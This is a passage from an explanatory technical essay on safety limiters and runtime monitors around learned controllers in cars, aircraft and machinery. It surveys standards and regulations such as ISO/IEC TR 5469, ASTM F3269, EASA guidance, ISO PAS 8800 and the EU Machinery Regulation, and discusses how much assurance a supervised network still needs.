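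These cases show why people disable or stop using automatic systems, but not how often false trips are the reason. Uber acted partly to prevent erratic behaviour, and the Qantas crew faced a real and unexplained fault. Engineers can reduce the temptation to disable a system by recording the cause of every trip and correcting checks that often trip falsely. The NF-15B team had to consider such a correction when its floating limiter tripped too readily. Engineers should also treat any change to a limit as a change to the safety design and analyse again what harm it may let through. After the Tempe accident, Uber made the Volvo's collision warning and emergency braking available again while its own system was driving.

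## What do standards and laws ask for?

Engineers who put a limiter around a network have few official texts to follow, because most safety standards predate learned controllers. IEC 61508 is the general standard for functional safety, which depends on control and protection systems working correctly. Industries have derived their own versions from it, such as ISO 26262 for road vehicles. The first international document on AI in functional safety was a Technical Report, ISO/IEC TR 5469, *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems* (2024). The Bureau of Indian Standards adopted it unchanged under the same title (2024). According to TR 5469, established functional safety standards do not cover AI, and some forbid it.

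### Switching and limiting in TR 5469

Clause 10.2 of TR 5469 describes three ways to build a safe system around a learned component. The system can switch to a conventional backup, use a supervisor to restrict the component to safe actions, or take a vote across several networks. Designers may combine these, but one is sufficient.

Clause 10.2.2 covers monitors that switch to a backup when they detect abnormal inputs, outputs or internal values. The backup may be another controller or a power cut. When a network has many inputs, simple bounds on them are unlikely to reveal gaps in its training data. A monitor can instead compare the output with a known boundary or with a second model. If the plant responds slowly, the monitor must switch while the backup can still reach a safe state without crossing a limit on the way, which is also the condition for Simplex switching. The monitor may itself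 be a learned component, but its developers must consider how independent it is of the network it monitors. The clause gives no detection rates or limits on false trips.

Clause 10.2.3 covers limiting, in which a conventional safety function calculates an acceptable range for the current input and keeps the network's output inside it. The clause warns that simple limits can be so tight that the network merely imitates the limiter, which removes the reason for using a network. It also warns that a range based only on the current input is usually unsuitable for a plant whose state responds to commands with a delay. The car's fixed clamp of −6 to +2 m/s² has this weakness. For plants with delayed responses, the clause suggests control barrier functions, mainly as a trigger for switching to a conventional stabilising controller.

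TR 5469 also classifies AI components by their role and by how well engineers can assure them. On the assurance scale, existing standards fully cover Class I. Class II needs additional methods, and no adequate methods were known for Class III when the report appeared. Deep networks usually fall into Class II or III.

| Usage level | Role of the AI component | Position of a Class III component |
|---|---|---|
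| A | Works inside the safety-related system | No known way to reduce the risk enough |
| B | Helps only to develop that system | No known way to reduce the risk enough |
| C | Is outside the safety function but can affect it indirectly | No known way to reduce the risk enough |
| D | Cannot affect the safety function, because of segregation and control of its behaviour | Existing standards are sufficient |

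A limiter would therefore help greatly if it moved a network to level D, but level C fits better. The example for level C is an AI technique that changes how often a safety system has to act, and a worse network makes the limiter intervene more often. The example for level D is a sandbox or hypervisor, software that isolates programs on the same computer from each other, whereas a network that steers through a limiter still moves the car. If level C is the right reading, a Class III network behind a limiter would still lack an accepted route to approval.

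### Ladkin's criticism

In *Functional Safety and Oracular Subsystems*, Ladkin (2024) argues that TR 5469 does not describe learned controllers properly and therefore does not adequately address the functional safety of adaptive controllers. In his account, the report assumes a model that stores knowledge and a conventional algorithm that queries it, for example to make a prediction. His counterexample is the NF-15B, whose networks changed the commands to the actuators, so a wrong output could cause harm directly. Any safety function therefore has to act between the adaptive controller and the actuators, as NASA's floating limiter did.

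His objection is weaker against the published text than against the wording he quotes. He quotes a description of "an algorithm and a model", but the published text describes a model and its parameters, and says that the parameters often contain knowledge about the system's purpose. Clause 10.2.3 also includes a diagram of a conventional safety function limiting a controller's output. But the classification supports his conclusion in another way, because it allows learning in service only at level D, and the NF-15B's networks learned while changing the aircraft's commands.

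A Technical Report contains no requirements, so nobody has to comply with it. Ladkin points out that courts and other organisations nevertheless treat such documents as evidence of what the profession considers good practice.

### The planned successor

ISO and IEC are developing a successor, TS 22440, as a Technical Specification, which can contain requirements. They originally planned a single document, but deleted that project in May 2024 (stage 20.98) and continued the work in three parts.

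Part 1 contains the requirements. Its scope includes the use of non-AI safety functions to keep an AI system safe, according to *Artificial intelligence*, a notice by the German standards body DIN of its adoption project. A conventional limiter around a network is such a function. ISO/IEC proposed Part 2 as guidance on the same subjects, and Part 3 will give examples. ISO/IEC lists Part 3 as a committee draft whose comment period closed on 11 April 2026, so the text can still change. Once published, the specification will be voluntary unless a law, regulator or contract requires it.

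### Aviation

ASTM International, an American standards body, published F3269, a standard practice specifically for run-time assurance, in 2017 and revised it in 2021. It applies to aircraft functions too complex for conventional assurance, whether or not they are learned. Developers must assure the monitor, the switch and the fallback (called the recovery function in F3269) to the level required for the hazard. F3269 is voluntary, but an aviation authority can accept it as a way to comply with the authority's rules.

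EASA's guidance focuses more on the network itself. Its March 2024 concept paper covers machine learning that assists people or works alongside them. *Statistical Analysis and Runtime Monitoring for an AI-based Autonomous Centerline Tracking System*, by He and Schumann, notes that EASA's guidelines list numerous assurance objectives. Many of these concern the training data, the learning process and the verification of the trained network. EASA treats an output monitor with a conventional backup as an additional layer, for the risk that remains when developers cannot fully meet the other objectives.

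The concept paper is not binding. In November 2025, EASA opened a consultation on a formal proposal, NPA 2025-07, to turn its work on trustworthy AI into regulatory guidance. Such a proposal has no legal force until the agency adopts it.

The industry bodies SAE and EUROCAE are jointly writing a standard, ARP6983/ED-324, for developing and approving aviation products that contain machine learning. It was still a draft in 2025. It concentrates on the development process and, in its first version, on components that finish learning before they enter service. It would therefore not cover a network that keeps learning in flight, like the NF-15B's.

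The FAA's special conditions for the A320 and the A321neo XLR, by contrast, bind the manufacturer. But they regulate the limiter and assume that the commands come from a pilot or a conventional autopilot.

### Road vehicles and machinery

In December 2024, ISO published PAS 8800, on safety and artificial intelligence in road vehicles (ISO, 2024). ISO can publish a PAS, or publicly available specification, faster than a full standard. Manufacturers that claim conformity with PAS 8800 must meet its requirements, but no law obliges them to claim conformity. PAS 8800 also includes a clause on applying ISO 26262 to AI systems. ISO 26262 already allows engineers to divide a safety requirement between a controller and an independent monitor, as in Palazzetti's drivetrain.

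The EU Machinery Regulation, 2023/1230, applies directly as law in every member state from 20 January 2027, when it replaces the Machinery Directive. Annex III of the regulation covers control systems with fully or partly "self-evolving" behaviour that operate with some autonomy. These systems must not cause a machine to act beyond its defined task and movement space, and people must be able to correct the machine at any time. The term "self-evolving" fits a component that keeps learning in service more clearly than one whose weights stay fixed after training.

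This rule limits what the machine does rather than the commands it receives, so a manufacturer could comply with a software limiter, mechanical stops or both. The movement space is easy to express in coordinates, but the task is harder to define. For example, a robot arm that sets a part down hard enough to break it has stayed inside its movement space, but whether it has stayed within its task depends on whether the manufacturer included the permitted force in the task's definition.

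The regulation also requires an independent body to assess safety components that rely on self-evolving machine learning. A manufacturer that uses a learned limiter may therefore need an assessment that a conventional limiter would not require.

| Text | What it covers on limiting | Binding? | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| TR 5469 | Describes switching to a backup and restricting outputs | No | Published January 2024 |
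| TS 22440 | Will set requirements that include conventional safety functions around AI | No | Part 3 in committee draft, April 2026 |
| ASTM F3269 | Trusted monitor and recovery function around a complex function | Only if an authority or contract requires it | Revised 2021 |
| EASA concept paper and NPA 2025-07 | Monitoring as a layer on top of assurance of the network (concept paper) | No | Concept paper 2024, consultation opened November 2025 |
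| ARP6983/ED-324 | Mainly the development of the learned component | No | Draft in 2025 |
| ISO/PAS 8800 | Applies ISO 26262 to AI in road vehicles | No | Published December 2024 |
| EU Machinery Regulation | Self-evolving systems must keep to a defined task and movement space | Yes | Applies from 20 January 2027 |

### Can a limiter reduce the assurance a network needs?

The texts differ on whether developers may do less to assure a network when a trusted limiter supervises it. Under ASTM F3269 they may, because the safety claim depends on the monitor and the recovery function. EASA expects developers to assure the network as far as they can and then add a monitor for the remaining risk. Under TR 5469, this depends on whether the limiter prevents the network from affecting safety. The Machinery Regulation's rule on movement specifies the result and lets the manufacturer decide how to divide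 the work.

The main argument for letting the rest of the system compensate for a network's errors is that large networks cannot meet the usual safety targets on their own. The National Academies compare an image classifier that is right 97.0% of the time with a common requirement for safety-critical systems, an error rate of one in a billion. They conclude that existing machine-learning methods cannot close this gap alone, so engineers must design systems that meet the target even though the learned components do not. On these figures, the rest of the system would have to catch all but one in 30 million of the network's errors. The comparison is rough, because many classification errors are harmless, but a rule that held the network itself to the full target would still exclude most large networks.

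A limiter is also much easier to assure than a network, and engineers do not have to assure it again each time they retrain the network, as with the updated agents on the X-62A.

The argument against doing less to assure a network because it has a limiter is that the limiter covers only the hazards its designers expressed as limits. If they overlooked a hazard, or could not describe it with measurable quantities, the network's own behaviour is the only protection. The Cruise robotaxi dragged a pedestrian at a speed that any practical limiter would have allowed. If a developer had relied on a speed limiter and done less to assure the car's software, they would have weakened the only part of the system that could have prevented this.

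Even for hazards the limiter does cover, its benefit depends on the network. Suppose the limiter fails to stop one dangerous command in 1,000.

| Dangerous commands from the network | Dangerous commands that reach the plant |
|---|---|
| One in 10 hours | One in 10,000 hours |
| One in 1,000 hours | One in a million hours |
| One in 100,000 hours | One in 100 million hours |

The same limiter gives results that differ by a factor of 10,000. To claim any figure, developers need evidence of how often the network gives dangerous commands, and collecting that evidence is part of assuring the network. They must also show that the limiter does not fail in the same situations as the network.

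The National Academies caution that additional safeguards may not fully compensate for a learned component that degrades or fails to recognise something. Some safeguards have the same weakness as the component they protect. According to the National Academies, for example, a detector that checks whether a car is still in the conditions it was designed for may itself rely on machine-learned vision and so make errors. They therefore also call for learned components that maintain a verified accuracy throughout their operational domain. Ladkin similarly thinks an adaptive controller must be accurate on every input in its operational envelope.

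These positions are easier to reconcile if developers decide hazard by hazard. With a limiter, they can justify less assurance of the network against a hazard if a limit describes that hazard completely, the limiter's sensors are independent of the network's, and the fallback has time to work. A hardover is a good candidate. For other hazards, the network should meet the same requirements as it would without a limiter.

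Developers can record this division in a safety case, a structured argument that supports each safety claim with evidence. The National Academies cite UL 4600, a standard for autonomous products, as a good example of this approach. In the car's safety case, a limiter with its own radar could support the claim that the car stops for a stationary obstacle the radar can detect. The claim that the car slows for a pedestrian about to step off the kerb would still depend on the network.
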